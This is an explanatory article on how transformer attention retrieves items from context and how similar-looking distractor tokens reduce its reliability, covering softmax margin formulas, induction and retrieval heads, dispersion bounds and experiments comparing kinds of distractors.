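# Distractor Tokens and the Reliability of Attention-Based Lookup in Transformers

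## How does a transformer look up an item, and what is a distractor?

A transformer is a neural network that processes its input as a sequence of tokens, which in text are words or pieces of words. Most large language models are transformers, and much of their work depends on finding something earlier in the input, such as a name, a phone number or the contract clause that answers a question. They find it using attention, which compares a vector computed at the current token with a vector computed at each earlier token and passes on the most information from the tokens whose vectors match best. A distractor is any token or passage that competes for this attention without being the right answer. Attention has no separate step that checks whether the best match is correct, so a wrong item that matches well enough can change the output.

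### From tokens to attention weights

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer. The network first turns each token into a vector. Attention by itself ignores order, so the network also needs a position encoding, which represents where each token stands in the sequence. The original design added a pattern of sines and cosines to each token's vector. Many later models instead take the vectors that attention compares and rotate each one by an angle that depends on its token's position.

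The token vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer reads the vector at every position and adds its own result to it, so the vector at any depth is the sum of the original token vector and everything earlier layers have added. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this sum the residual stream. The residual stream at one token can carry information about other tokens, and lookup depends on this.

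An attention layer contains several heads that work in parallel. The original transformer had eight per layer. Each head multiplies the residual stream at every position by three learned matrices and so produces three vectors: a query (what the position looks for), a key (what other positions can match it by) and a value (what it passes on when matched). For a query q and the key kⱼ of token j, the score is the scaled dot product

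sⱼ = q · kⱼ / √d

where d is the number of components in each vector. The softmax function then turns the scores into attention weights:

αⱼ = exp(sⱼ) / (exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + … + exp(sₙ))

The weights are all positive and sum to one. In a language model, a mask removes later tokens, so the sum covers only the current token and those before it. Some methods also divide the scores by a number called the temperature before softmax. A lower temperature concentrates weight on the highest scores.

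The head's output is the weighted sum of the values, α₁v₁ + α₂v₂ + … + αₙvₙ. Another matrix then projects this sum back into the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues show that the heads of a layer act independently and that their outputs add up. One head that attends to the wrong token therefore does not determine the model's answer by itself, since other heads write to the same stream.

### A worked example

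Suppose an input lists two office phone extensions, "Anna 8" and "Anne 2", along with some unrelated words, and ends with "Anna" again. The correct next token is "8". To keep the arithmetic short, we will look at one attention head and only four of the earlier tokens.

| Earlier token | Role | Score | Weight | Weight if the near-match also scores 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 (after "Anna") | target | 3 | 0.68 | 0.48 |
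| 2 (after "Anne") | near-match | 2 | 0.25 | 0.48 |
| rain | filler | 0 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| fell | filler | 0 | 0.03 | 0.02 |

The exponentials of 3, 2, 0 and 0 are about 20.1, 7.4, 1 and 1, which add up to 29.5. The target's weight is 20.1 divided by 29.5, or 0.68. Even though the target has the highest score, a quarter of what the head passes on comes from the wrong person's extension. The final answer may still be 8, because later layers can favour the larger contribution. If the near-match also scores 3, the head passes on both extensions in equal parts.

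A dictionary in a computer program, by contrast, returns the entry stored under the requested key or reports that there is none. *Latest Exact Match Attention* (Brösamle, 2026) presents a form of attention that works this way. This attention reduces every query and key to a string of plus and minus ones, then returns the value of the most recent key that matches the query in every component. If no key matches, it returns a vector of zeros. In the example, Anne's extension would contribute nothing if its key differed from the query in even one component.

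Softmax attention weights always sum to one, so a head must attend to something even when no token matches. Training can partly offset this. Elhage and colleagues observed that, when nothing matches, some heads attend to a default position, often the first token, where the value vector is small, so the head adds little to the output.

### Associative recall

To study lookup on its own, researchers use a test called associative recall. The input lists key-value pairs of symbols and then repeats one key, and the model must return its value. Arora, Rathi and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic evaluation of Transformers and state space models*, give the example "A 2 C 3 F 9 D 1 C", where the correct continuation is 3. Here "key" and "value" mean tokens in the list, not the vectors inside a head, though both uses come from the idea of a dictionary.

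Ordinary text often requires more than one such lookup. *Zoology* (Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues, 2023) therefore proposed a version with many queries: after "A 4 B 3 C 6 F 1 E 2", the model receives A, C, F, E and B and must answer 4, 6, 1, 2 and 3. The paper also estimated how much recall matters in real documents by counting tokens that complete a two-token phrase that had already appeared in the document but was rare in training. These tokens made up 6.4% of the text but accounted for 82% of the average gap in prediction quality between transformers and a family of architectures that use less compute and have no attention.

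Transformers do very well on the clean version of the test. In *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025) trained small models on lists of 16 pairs, and the transformer answered every query correctly. Mamba, which compresses its input into a state of fixed size, reached 97.8%. An LSTM, an older recurrent design, scored 0.5%, no better than guessing. But the test draws its keys at random from 256 symbols, so it doesn't include keys chosen to resemble each other. A perfect score is therefore only weak evidence that a transformer can find the right entry in a list that contains both Anna and Anne.

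### Induction heads

In the worked example, the head attended to the token 8 because its key matched "Anna", but the example did not explain how a number's key could match a name. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) points out that the two tokens initially share no information, which is why the lookup needs two attention layers.

Elhage and colleagues worked out the mechanism in small transformers made only of attention layers. A head in an earlier layer attends from each token to the one just before it and writes information about that previous token into the residual stream. The position of 8 then carries a tag that amounts to "preceded by Anna". A head in a later layer, called the induction head, computes its keys from these tags and its query from the current token. When "Anna" appears again, its query matches the tag at 8, so the induction head attends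 to 8 and its output raises the probability that 8 comes next.

Arora, Rathi and colleagues tested this account causally with activation patching, which copies an internal activation from one run of a model into another to see whether it produces the output. They trained small transformers on lists of 32 pairs. In all but the narrowest models, the probability of the right answer was close to 100%, and it fell to about 5% when they corrupted the relevant key in the list. They then restored the original vector entering the second layer, one position at a time. Restoring it at the value token brought the probability back to nearly 100%, while restoring it at the key's own position or at the final query left the probability at about 5%. This indicates that the information linking the pair is at the value token by the second layer, as the tagging account predicts.

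The mechanism is less well understood in larger models. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) define an induction head as one that, on repeated sequences of random tokens, attends to the token that followed the current token's earlier occurrence and raises the probability of the attended token. According to the blog post *Some common confusion about induction heads*, a head can pass this test without using the two-step mechanism, and may do other things on natural text. For example, some induction heads match on more than one preceding token.

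Heads in large models also match on more than identity. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, studied how Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a passage that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after "Aunt". The relevant heads' scores at "Sally" combined a component for names in general with a more specific one for names of aunts and uncles. When the researchers suppressed the aunt-or-uncle component in the keys at "Sally", the model stopped repeating the name and predicted generic aunts' names instead. Because such a score adds up partial resemblances, another relative's name elsewhere in the passage could receive part of it, and this is how a near-match arises in natural text.

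A distractor can also match the query exactly. In the sequence "A B … A C … A", both B and C carry the tag "preceded by A" after the tagging step, so the final A matches both. Unless the head also uses position or a longer stretch of context, it has no basis for favoring either. This happens constantly in ordinary language. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of "the", which precedes many different nouns in any text. Brösamle found that small softmax transformers spread their predictions over the competing continuations.

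### Retrieval heads

An induction head continues a repeated pattern. Answering a question about a long document requires a looser kind of lookup, since the question seldom repeats the wording just before the answer. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, looked for the heads responsible. They inserted a sentence, the "needle", into a long unrelated text and asked a question that only this sentence answers. One needle described eating a sandwich in Dolores Park on a sunny day as the best way to spend time in San Francisco. As the model wrote each token of its answer, they checked which token received each head's largest attention weight. They counted that token as copied by the head if it was in the needle and matched the token being written. A head's retrieval score is the fraction of the needle's tokens that it copied, averaged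 over roughly 600 tests per model.

Wu and colleagues counted any head with a score above 0.1 as a retrieval head, and between 3% and 6% of heads qualified. That count depends on a chosen cut-off, which *From Interpretability to Performance* (2026) treats as an adjustable setting, so it is weaker evidence than the causal results. When Wu and colleagues disabled the 50 highest-scoring heads, about 5% of the total, every model's score on the needle test fell below 50. Disabling 50 random heads lowered scores much less.

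Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking*, scored each head by the total attention from the words of a question to the passage that answers it, using realistic tasks instead of needle tests. In the open model Llama-3.1-8B, only 8 of the top 32 heads by this score were also in the top 32 by the older score. Disabling the new set of 32 caused almost complete failure on the needle test, while disabling the older set caused a much smaller decline.

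In their test, Wu and colleagues made sure that the needle was unrelated to the surrounding text, so a head could score well just by telling a relevant sentence from irrelevant ones. Zhang and colleagues argue that realistic distractors better reveal which heads can separate the right passage from others that resemble it.

### Names for the competitors

A slightly longer list of extensions illustrates the remaining terms:

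Anna 5, Anne 2, rain fell all day, Anna 8, Anna

Suppose the task is to give Anna's most recent extension. The target, the item the model must retrieve, is 8. Because Anne resembles Anna, the 2 is a near-match, a distractor whose key scores close to the target's. Papers also call near-matches hard distractors or hard negatives. The words "rain fell all day" are filler, unrelated text whose keys score far below the target's. The 5 is a lure, a near-match with the right content at the wrong position. It belongs to Anna but isn't her most recent extension. If the task asked for Anna's first extension, 5 would be the target and 8 the lure.

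The margin is the target's score minus a distractor's score. In the worked example, the margin is 1 over Anne's extension and 3 over "rain". For a head that ignores position, the margin over the lure is 0. Margins matter more than the scores themselves because adding the same amount to every score leaves the attention weights unchanged. If the margin is negative, the distractor receives more weight than the target. Each head computes its own queries and keys, so it has its own margins, and a token that is a near-match for one head may be filler for another.

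Distractors also differ in origin. In an experiment, a researcher can choose "Anne" because it resembles "Anna", then run the same input without it and attribute any change in the answer to the distractor. Other distractors arise by chance, either from the text itself, as when two people in an address list share a surname, or from keys that happen to align with a query. Vaswani and colleagues chose the scaling factor √d with a simple case in mind, in which the components of a query and a key are independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1. Their dot product then has variance d, so dividing it by √d gives a score with a standard deviation of 1. On that assumption, roughly one unrelated token in 44 would score above 2, as high as the near-match in the worked example. Learned keys are not independent random numbers, so this figure is only a rough guide, but a long document has many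 tokens that could match by accident.

Some errors in the needle tests fit this description. Wu and colleagues found cases in which the retrieval heads were active but attended to the wrong part of the text, and the model answered from that part. This happened even with every head intact and a haystack chosen to be irrelevant.

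## How close must a distractor's score come to the target's to take over?

How close a distractor's score must come to the target's depends on how many distractors there are. A single distractor must score higher than the target to receive more attention weight, but many distractors can together receive more weight than the target even when each scores far below it.

### The weight formula

Suppose the target's score is s and each of K distractors scores s − Δ, so the target has the same margin Δ over all of them. The target's attention weight is

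α = exp(s) / (exp(s) + K · exp(s − Δ)) = 1 / (1 + K · e^(−Δ))

The score s cancels, so the target's share of the weight depends only on the number of distractors, K, and the margin, Δ. The target keeps half the weight when K · e^(−Δ) = 1, or Δ = ln K. To keep a larger share p, its margin must exceed ln K by ln(p / (1 − p)), which is 2.2 for a share of 90%.

| Number of distractors | Margin needed for half the weight | Margin needed for 90% |
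|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2.2 |
| 10 | 2.3 | 4.5 |
| 1,000 | 6.9 | 9.1 |
| 100,000 | 11.5 | 13.7 |

When the margins differ, each distractor adds its own term to the denominator:

α = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ₁) + e^(−Δ₂) + … )

The exponential falls so fast that one close distractor can outweigh thousands of distant ones. A filler token at margin 10 adds e^(−10), or about 0.000045. A thousand of them add 0.045 and leave the target with a weight of 0.96. One more token that ties with the target adds 1, as much as about 22,000 filler tokens at margin 10, and cuts the target's weight to 0.49. The extra token lowers the target's weight even before it ties, to 0.85 at margin 2 and 0.71 at margin 1. When it outscores the target by 2 (margin −2), the target keeps only 0.12.

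*The First Drop of Ink* (2026) found that, in a language model's retrieval heads, similar distractor passages scored 5.83 higher than unrelated ones, so each token of a similar passage added about 340 times as much to the softmax denominator. In a long text of filler, the first few near-matches therefore cause most of the drop in the target's attention weight.

Dividing the scores by a temperature also divides the margins between them. At a temperature of one half, a margin of 10 becomes 20, and the thousand filler tokens together get only about two millionths of the attention weight. A tie remains a tie at any temperature, however, and if a distractor already outscores the target, lowering the temperature increases its weight relative to the target.

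Bansal, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Let's (not) just put things in Context*, prove two bounds that hold for any mixture of margins. If at least m distractors come within Δ of the target's score, the target's weight is at most 1 / (1 + m · e^(−Δ)). If the input has T tokens and the target leads every other token by at least ln((T − 1)(1 − ε) / ε), its weight is at least 1 − ε. For 10,000 tokens and a weight of 90%, that lead is 11.4. This lead is enough even in the worst case, and a head can reach the same weight with a smaller one when most tokens score far lower. But the required margin grows with the logarithm of the input's length if a constant fraction of tokens stays within a fixed distance of the target's score. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) derives the same growth and cautions that ordinary training may not produce it when the relevant facts are sparse.

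### Bounded scores and dispersion

The required margin can grow without limit, but the margin that a trained head can produce cannot. Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, begin with a head whose scores all lie between two constants, m and M. At temperature θ, no token's exponential exceeds e^(M/θ), and the sum over n tokens is at least n · e^(m/θ). Every attention weight is therefore at most

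(1/n) · e^((M − m)/θ)

As n grows, this limit falls to zero for every token, the target included. Veličković and colleagues call the effect dispersion.

Their main theorem shows that transformers satisfy the assumption of bounded scores. It requires a finite vocabulary, continuous layers, a temperature above zero and a head that attends to the whole input. A finite vocabulary gives the network a finite set of starting vectors. Continuous feedforward layers map bounded regions to bounded regions, and attention outputs weighted averages, which stay within the region that the values span. Queries, keys and their dot products therefore stay within bounds that do not depend on input length. As the input grows, every token's weight eventually falls below any chosen level, however sharply the head focuses on short inputs.

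That length can be millions of tokens. Veličković and colleagues gave a code file of about 4,000 tokens to two of Google's open Gemma models and measured the difference between the highest and lowest score in each head. The average was 5.69 in the 2-billion-parameter model and 5.82 in the 7-billion-parameter one. At a temperature of 1, a head with a difference of 5.69 can give a single token at most 7% of its attention in a text of that length. But the largest difference in the smaller model was 14.78, and a head with that difference could still give one token half its attention in a text of about 2.6 million tokens. The larger model had a head with a difference of 32.74. The theorem alone therefore does not explain failures in the sharpest heads at the lengths people use today. Those heads fail sooner only if some distractors score well above the minimum.

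Veličković and colleagues also trained a small network with a single attention head to return the class label of the highest-priority item in a set. Each item had a random priority between 0 and 1 and one of ten labels. The training sets had 5 to 16 items. The table gives the accuracy on larger sets, averaged over ten training runs.

| Items in the set | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 16 | 98.6% |
| 128 | 89.7% |
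| 1,024 | 53.8% |
| 16,384 | 12.4% |

Guessing would give 10%. The plotted attention weights move closer to uniform as the sets grow, as the theorem predicts. But because priorities are drawn at random from a fixed range, larger sets also contain closer runners-up. The expected gap between the two highest priorities is about 0.06 for 16 items and 0.00006 for 16,384. The fall in accuracy therefore reflects both the growing number of distant items and the presence of near-matches, and in some of the larger sets the highest-priority item did not receive the highest score.

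Dispersion must eventually cause errors, at least in a network with one head. Veličković and colleagues consider an input with one copy of a high-ranking symbol and many copies of a lower-ranking one. Once the weight on the high-ranking symbol falls below the precision of the computer's arithmetic, the head produces the same output as it does for an input without that symbol. The network then gives both inputs the same answer, which is wrong for one of them.

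### The highest of many random scores

Dispersion concerns the combined weight of many tokens. Ghaffari, Fatehi and colleagues (2026), in *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models*, calculate a different risk, that at least one distractor among many scores high by chance. Their theorem makes three assumptions:

- The target's score never exceeds a fixed limit γ.
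- The N distractors have independent scores from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ.
- When the target's weight falls below a threshold ρ, the model answers correctly at most a fraction a₀ of the time. This base accuracy could come from guessing or from what the model already knows.

A single distractor can push the target's weight down to ρ if its score reaches the cutoff

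b = γ + τ · ln((1 − ρ)/ρ)

where τ is the temperature. If the model needs half of the attention on the target, the logarithm is zero and the cutoff is simply γ. If a tenth is enough, the cutoff rises by 2.2τ. One normal score stays below the cutoff with probability Φ(b/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and N independent scores all do so with probability Φ(b/σ)^N. Ghaffari and colleagues conclude that

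accuracy ≤ a₀ + (1 − a₀) · Φ(b/σ)^N

If the cutoff is three standard deviations, a single distractor stays below it 99.87% of the time. With a base accuracy of zero, accuracy is then at most about 0.87 with 100 distractors and at most about 0.26 with 1,000. On a four-option multiple-choice task, where guessing gives 25%, the limit at 1,000 distractors would be 0.44.

The formula also gives the cutoff needed for a desired accuracy. For 90% accuracy with zero base accuracy, the cutoff is about 3.7 standard deviations at 1,000 distractors and 5.2 at a million. For large N, it grows as σ√(2 ln N), much more slowly than the ln K in the weight formula.

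The slower growth is possible because the theorem covers only one way to fail. A target can outscore every distractor and still receive little of the attention, because the distractors' combined weight is larger. Suppose the temperature and the standard deviation are both 1, there are 1,000 distractors and the target scores 4. The target has the highest score in about 97% of inputs. But each distractor contributes e^0.5, or 1.65, on average, for a total of about 1,650, while the target contributes e⁴, or 55, and so receives about 3% of the attention. To receive half, it would need a score of about ln 1,000 + 0.5, which is 7.4. A margin of √(2 ln N) is therefore necessary but not sufficient, and at a fixed temperature the margin must be of order ln N to offset the growing denominator. Ghaffari and colleagues list this growth as a second way to fail.

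The two requirements meet if the temperature falls as distractors accumulate. Park (2026), in *Beyond Multiplicity Correction*, uses a result from statistical physics that here gives the score needed for half the weight as roughly

τ · ln N + σ²/(2τ)

Lowering the temperature shrinks the first term, which comes from the number of distractors, and enlarges the second, which comes from the unusually high scores among them. The required score reaches its minimum, σ√(2 ln N), at a temperature of σ/√(2 ln N). In the example, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.27 reduces the required score from 7.4 to 3.7. Lowering it further doesn't help, because the highest-scoring distractor then dominates the sum.

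How fast the temperature should fall as the number of tokens n grows depends on how the scores are spread. Published rules differ, with some multiplying the scores by a factor of order √(ln n) and others by ln n or even (ln n)². Hayase and Karakida (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Critical Scaling of Inverse Temperature in Self-Attention*, trace the difference to assumptions about how scores are distributed near the highest one. They define N(t) as the number of tokens, including the top one, whose scores lie within t of the highest score. The critical multiplier is the largest value of ln N(t) / t over all gaps t. The two highest-scoring tokens receive nearly equal weights when the multiplier is far below this value, and one token receives almost all the weight when it is far above.

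This applies the weight formula at every distance from the top score. For a target and 1,000 filler tokens at a gap of 10, the critical multiplier is ln 1,001 / 10, or 0.69, so unmodified scores already suffice. Adding one near-match at a gap of 0.1 raises the critical multiplier tenfold, to ln 2 / 0.1, or 6.9. With an exact tie, no multiplier is large enough. If the gaps between the top scores stay constant as the text length n grows, the multiplier must grow as ln n. *Critical attention scaling in long-context transformers* (2025) analyzes this case. For independent normal scores, the multiplier grows as √(ln n).

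Experiments on trained models have not produced a single rule either. Hayase and Karakida ran the open model Qwen-7B-Chat on texts longer than its training window and multiplied its scores by various powers of ln n. The model predicted text best with powers between 2 and 2.5. But when they trained a small GPT model that could learn a separate multiplier for each length, the multipliers grew roughly as ln n to the power 0.4 or 0.5. They attribute the difference partly to the different ways prediction quality and learned multipliers average over a model's heads and positions.

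Ghaffari and colleagues checked how closely real attention fits their assumptions. They hid a secret code among 20, 50 or 100 other sentences and recorded how much attention each sentence received in every head of two open models, Gemma-3-4B and Llama-3-8B. They took logarithms of these values and standardized them. In Gemma the values were not normally distributed at any length, and at 100 sentences neither model's values were independent. Ghaffari and colleagues still consider √(2 ln N) a useful guide to the highest value, since Llama's average maximum was 93% to 97% of it.

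That agreement is weaker support for the theorem than it seems, because √(2 ln N) overstates the expected maximum of independent normal scores when N is this small. The expected maximum is 1.87 for 20 scores and 2.51 for 100. Llama's maxima were 2.29 and 2.96, so its highest distractors stood out more than the theorem's model predicts. Gemma's average maximum at 50 sentences was 4.18, far above the 2.80 that √(2 ln N) gives. Gemma still retrieved the code correctly in all 30 trials, because filler scores can vary widely while staying well below the target's. Ghaffari and colleagues therefore interpret N as an effective count that includes only distractors with a real chance of scoring near the target.

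### When distractors come in groups

Distractor scores are seldom independent because long inputs often repeat text, as when a contract restates its terms or a search returns several copies of one article. Park separates two effects of this repetition that are easy to confuse.

Adding duplicates of a distractor always hurts. Seven extra copies with the same score multiply its contribution by eight, as if its score had risen by ln 8, or 2.1. By contrast, Park proves that if scores within a group become correlated, while the number of distractors and the distribution of each score stay the same, the expected logarithm of the distractors' total contribution falls or stays the same. The average total does not change, but the total varies more between inputs. A few inputs have many high scores at once, and most have fewer, because scores that move together give fewer independent chances of an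 extreme. The result is an average over inputs, so correlation can still hurt on a particular one.

To find out how strong the target must be, Park uses a model in which the number of distractors grows exponentially with d, the number of components in a key. These distractors form about e^(α₁d) groups of about e^(α₂d) tokens each. Every distractor score has mean 0 and variance d. Two scores in the same group have correlation ρ (a different quantity from Ghaffari's threshold), while scores in different groups are independent. Each distractor score is thus the sum of a part shared by the whole group, with variance ρd, and a part specific to the token, with variance (1 − ρ)d. The target belongs to no group and has a score of about s · d, where Park calls s the signal. Retrieval succeeds if the target's weight approaches 1 as d grows.

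Count correction, one remedy for repetition, divides each token's weight by the size of its group, so a group of 1,000 near-copies gains no advantage from its size. But one token in the group can still score so high that its exponential dominates the group's average. Park proves that count correction succeeds only if the signal exceeds √(2α₁), even with the best temperature chosen after seeing all the scores. This threshold matches the maximum score when each group contributes one independent score. For M such scores with standard deviation √d, the maximum is about √d · √(2 ln M), which equals d√(2α₁) when M is e^(α₁d).

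The alternative is to average the scores in each group before exponentiating. The token-specific parts then cancel almost completely and leave the shared part, whose variance is ρ times that of the full score, so the threshold falls to √(2ρα₁). In one of Park's simulations, α₁ is 0.08, α₂ is 0.12 and ρ is 0.65. The formulas give a required signal of 0.61 for ordinary attention at its best temperature, 0.40 with count correction and 0.32 with averaging.

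In this basic model the target is the only item without a group, so group size alone could identify it. Park therefore adds many single distractors, though exponentially fewer than there are groups, and averaging still has the lower threshold.

Averaging helps only if the groups are right and the target is not in any of them. Park tested this with sentences from BANKING77, a collection of customers' banking questions, each labeled with one of 77 intents, or reasons for contacting the bank. Park computed the scores with a pretrained sentence encoder and grouped the sentences by label. Each context contained all 77 intents, and in most conditions 38 of the 76 wrong ones appeared several times. The table shows the average share of attention on the correct intent over 924 questions, with the temperature tuned separately for each method.

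| Context | Ordinary attention | Count correction | Averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sentence per intent | 0.379 | 0.379 | 0.379 |
| 38 wrong intents with eight identical copies | 0.288 | 0.379 | 0.379 |
| 38 wrong intents with eight different sentences | 0.234 | 0.342 | 0.440 |
| The same, with four relevant sentences | 0.614 | 0.626 | 0.465 |
| Eight-sentence groups, with three wrong sentences moved into the relevant group | 0.234 | 0.243 | 0.005 |

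Count correction completely undoes the harm from identical copies, and averaging adds nothing. Averaging does better than count correction when the sentences within each wrong group differ, as the theory predicts. Keeping one random sentence per group gives only 0.375, so most of the gain does not come from shortening the context.

In the last two rows, averaging discards useful evidence. When four sentences express the relevant intent, one may match the question especially well, but averaging mixes its high score with three lower ones. Averaging does more harm when a group contains one relevant sentence and three wrong ones, because the relevant value also makes up only a quarter of the group's output.

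The experiment does not confirm the theorem's strongest claim, that averaging can succeed where count correction fails at every temperature. When Park let count correction use the best temperature for each question, chosen with knowledge of the right answer, it reached 0.511 in the third condition, above averaging's 0.440. The experiment also used similarities between whole sentences as scores, and these may be distributed quite differently from the scores inside an attention head.

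### What one-step models of attention omit

All of these results describe a single comparison between a query and a set of keys, and they measure success by the target's weight. But a head outputs a weighted average of values, so the effect of losing weight depends on the values of the tokens that gain it. Suppose the target keeps half of the weight and 1,000 filler tokens share the rest equally. If the fillers' values point in unrelated directions, they largely cancel, and their average is about 3% as long as one of them. If a single near-match takes that half instead, nothing cancels its value, and the output is an equal mix of the target's value and a wrong one. Park proves that a high weight on the target guarantees an output close to the target's value, but the output can also be close to that value when the weight is not high.

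More attention on the target also does not necessarily improve the answer. Park replaced the attention calculation in the last layer of DistilBERT, a small language model, on a task with eight possible answers. When a single relevant item competed with groups of repeated or related facts, averaging gave it slightly more weight than count correction did, yet lowered the probability of the right answer by about 0.002. Even without groups, the model was right only 13.1% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing, so the test is weak evidence about models that can do the task.

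A failure in one layer of a transformer need not carry over to the next. If attention disperses in one layer, it tends to narrow the range of scores in the following one, but Veličković and colleagues point out that the residual stream preserves differences between tokens, which later layers can amplify again. Their theorem still applies to every head that attends to the whole input, but it does not give the input length at which a particular layer will fail.

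A language model can also write intermediate text before it answers, and each new token has its own queries. Bansal and colleagues prove that, in a single attention layer, the share of the target's value that each of these tokens receives equals its attention weight on the target. The extra tokens therefore help only if at least one of them puts substantial attention weight on the target. In their tests, Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters looked for one bug in a code repository or one error in a transaction log. Writing out reasoning improved accuracy on short inputs but made little difference on the longest. This fits the bound, but a longer log contains more transactions to check, so attention may not be the only cause of the fall in accuracy.

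Finally, the formulas take the scores as given, but a transformer computes them from the text. A distractor placed before the target can change the target's key, because earlier layers mix information from preceding tokens into it. In a left-to-right language model, a distractor placed after the target cannot change the target's key, but it can still change the query. Adding one sentence may therefore change the target's margin over every other token, which formulas with fixed margins leave out.

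## How are distractors made to resemble the right item, and which resemblance does most harm?

Experimenters can control a distractor's attention score only indirectly, through its text, and a resemblance that is obvious to a reader may hardly affect the model's keys. Researchers have therefore tried several kinds of resemblance and compared the resulting errors. In the most direct comparison so far, records that shared only the target's layout caused more errors than records that also shared its surname, though the difference comes from only a handful of wrong answers.

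### Six kinds of resemblance

Ghaffari and colleagues asked language models about characters from well-known novels. One question was "What is Stannis Baratheon's castle?" The record with the answer followed the template "Authoritative record: X's castle is Y", where X was Stannis Baratheon and Y was Dragonstone. The first three distractors in the table follow the study's designs, and the other three extend the example.

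| Resemblance to the target | Example of a distractor |
|---|---|
| Shared topic | The river Trident flows through the Riverlands |
| Shared record format | Eddard Stark's castle is Winterfell |
| Similar name | Renly Baratheon's castle is Storm's End |
| Shared words in the key | Stannis Baratheon's ship is the Fury |
| Same key, another value | Stannis Baratheon's castle is Storm's End |
| Same content, another position | Dragonstone stands three places back in a list, and the question asks about two places back |

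These kinds of distractor overlap. For example, the record about Renly shares the target's topic and format as well as the surname. A distractor with the same key but a different value requires a rule about which value counts, such as the most recent one. The last kind is the lure, as in the N-back task, where a model must decide whether the current item matches the one N places earlier. *Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory* (2026) tests language models on this task. A distractor need not resemble the target, since an optimizer can also search for tokens whose keys score high.

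### What a fair test needs

Adding a distractor can lower accuracy for reasons other than attention to the wrong item, so a fair test has to rule those out.

A distractor must not contain the answer, or a model that reads it may still answer correctly. *The First Drop of Ink* used GPT-4o-mini to check every similar passage and discarded any that gave the answer, even in paraphrase. Exact string matching would miss some of these passages because it treats "Bill Clinton" and "William Jefferson Clinton" as different answers.

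Adding a distractor also makes the input longer. *MUDDLE* (2026), a test of document understanding, therefore keeps the source document the same and compares adding on-topic documents with adding random documents of the same length. A search finds on-topic candidates, a model filters them, and people confirm that they lack the answer.

The target's position also affects accuracy. Ghaffari and colleagues tested the open model Gemma-3-4B on 40 questions with 20 passages each. The model answered 52.5% correctly when the right passage came first and between 32.5% and 40% when it was in one of four later positions. When the right passage always came first, accuracy was 55% with either 10 or 30 passages. A distractor placed before the target could therefore seem harmful just because it pushes the target back.

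The experimenter also has to know how often a guess would succeed. Ghaffari and colleagues ran a variant of their secret-code test on Gemma-3-4B, replacing some of the 50 filler sentences with decoys that had the target's wording but a different number. Accuracy fell from 100% to 67% with one decoy, 33% with two and 7% with five. But if the sentences differ only in the number, nothing in the text indicates which number is right, and a model picking a code at random would score 50%, 33% and 17%. With 15 trials per condition, the results are hard to distinguish from guessing, so they do not show that the model failed at a lookup it could have done. When the distractors instead used labels such as "backup code", the question had one right answer, and accuracy stayed at 100% with 20, 50 and 100 distractors.

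Finally, the experimenter should check whether each wrong answer matches a decoy's value. A match means the model confused two items in the text, which is a different failure from refusing to answer or returning something absent from the text.

### Shared format against similar names

Ghaffari and colleagues applied most of these controls in their main comparison. Each input had 300 records, one with the answer and 299 distractors, and came to about 20,000 tokens. They padded the distractors to a fixed number of words and balanced the target's position between the beginning, middle and end. The model had to return the answer and the identifier of the record it came from. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 each received 60 questions in four versions, which differed only in the distractors:

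- Filler records described unrelated objects.
- Same-domain records gave other kinds of facts from the same fictional world.
- Same-format records used the target's exact template for clearly different characters.
- Near-alias records used the template for characters with the target's surname.

The table gives accuracy on the calls that returned a response, with the number of such calls in brackets. Name overlap is the share of three-letter sequences that a distractor's name has in common with the target's, averaged over the distractors.

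| Distractors | Name overlap | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated filler | 0.004 | 1.000 (51) | 1.000 (60) |
| Same domain | 0.005 | 1.000 (36) | 1.000 (60) |
| Same format | 0.010 | 0.889 (36) | 0.967 (60) |
| Near-alias | 0.317 | 1.000 (32) | 0.983 (60) |

Distractors that shared only the target's topic did no measurable harm. Those that shared its format did some, and those that also shared its surname (near-aliases) seemed to do less. Ghaffari and colleagues call this a paradox and suggest that the model can still distinguish near-aliases by first name, whereas structurally identical records offer fewer distinguishing features. They present this as an untested hypothesis, and it does not fit their own design well. Both kinds of record have the same structure, but near-aliases differ from the target only in first name, while same-format records differ in surname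 too. If attention scores add up partial matches, a shared surname should raise a distractor's score. No character in these books has 299 named relatives, so the near-alias inputs probably contained repeated or invented names, which may have made them easier in some other way.

These differences may also be due to chance. With same-format records, Claude made four errors and GPT-4.1 made two; with near-aliases, GPT-4.1 made one. Only Claude's drop from filler to same-format records was statistically significant, with a 95% interval of 2.8 to 22.2 percentage points that Ghaffari and colleagues obtained by resampling the questions. An exact test on four disagreements in the same direction gives a p-value of 0.125, above the usual threshold of 0.05, and the resampled interval would have reached zero if Claude had made one fewer error. Ghaffari and colleagues did not directly test the difference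 between same-format and near-alias records.

Failed calls weaken the comparison further. Claude's service failed on 35% of calls, mostly because of rate limits and timeouts, and these failures may have removed some of the harder inputs. The researchers expanded the design to 1,840 calls for the open model Gemma 3 (12B), but the service rejected 96% of them, mainly because the inputs exceeded its length limit. Only 72 calls succeeded, about 16 with same-format records and 14 with near-aliases, so Gemma's accuracies of roughly 0.85 and 0.89 on these two conditions differ by about one answer.

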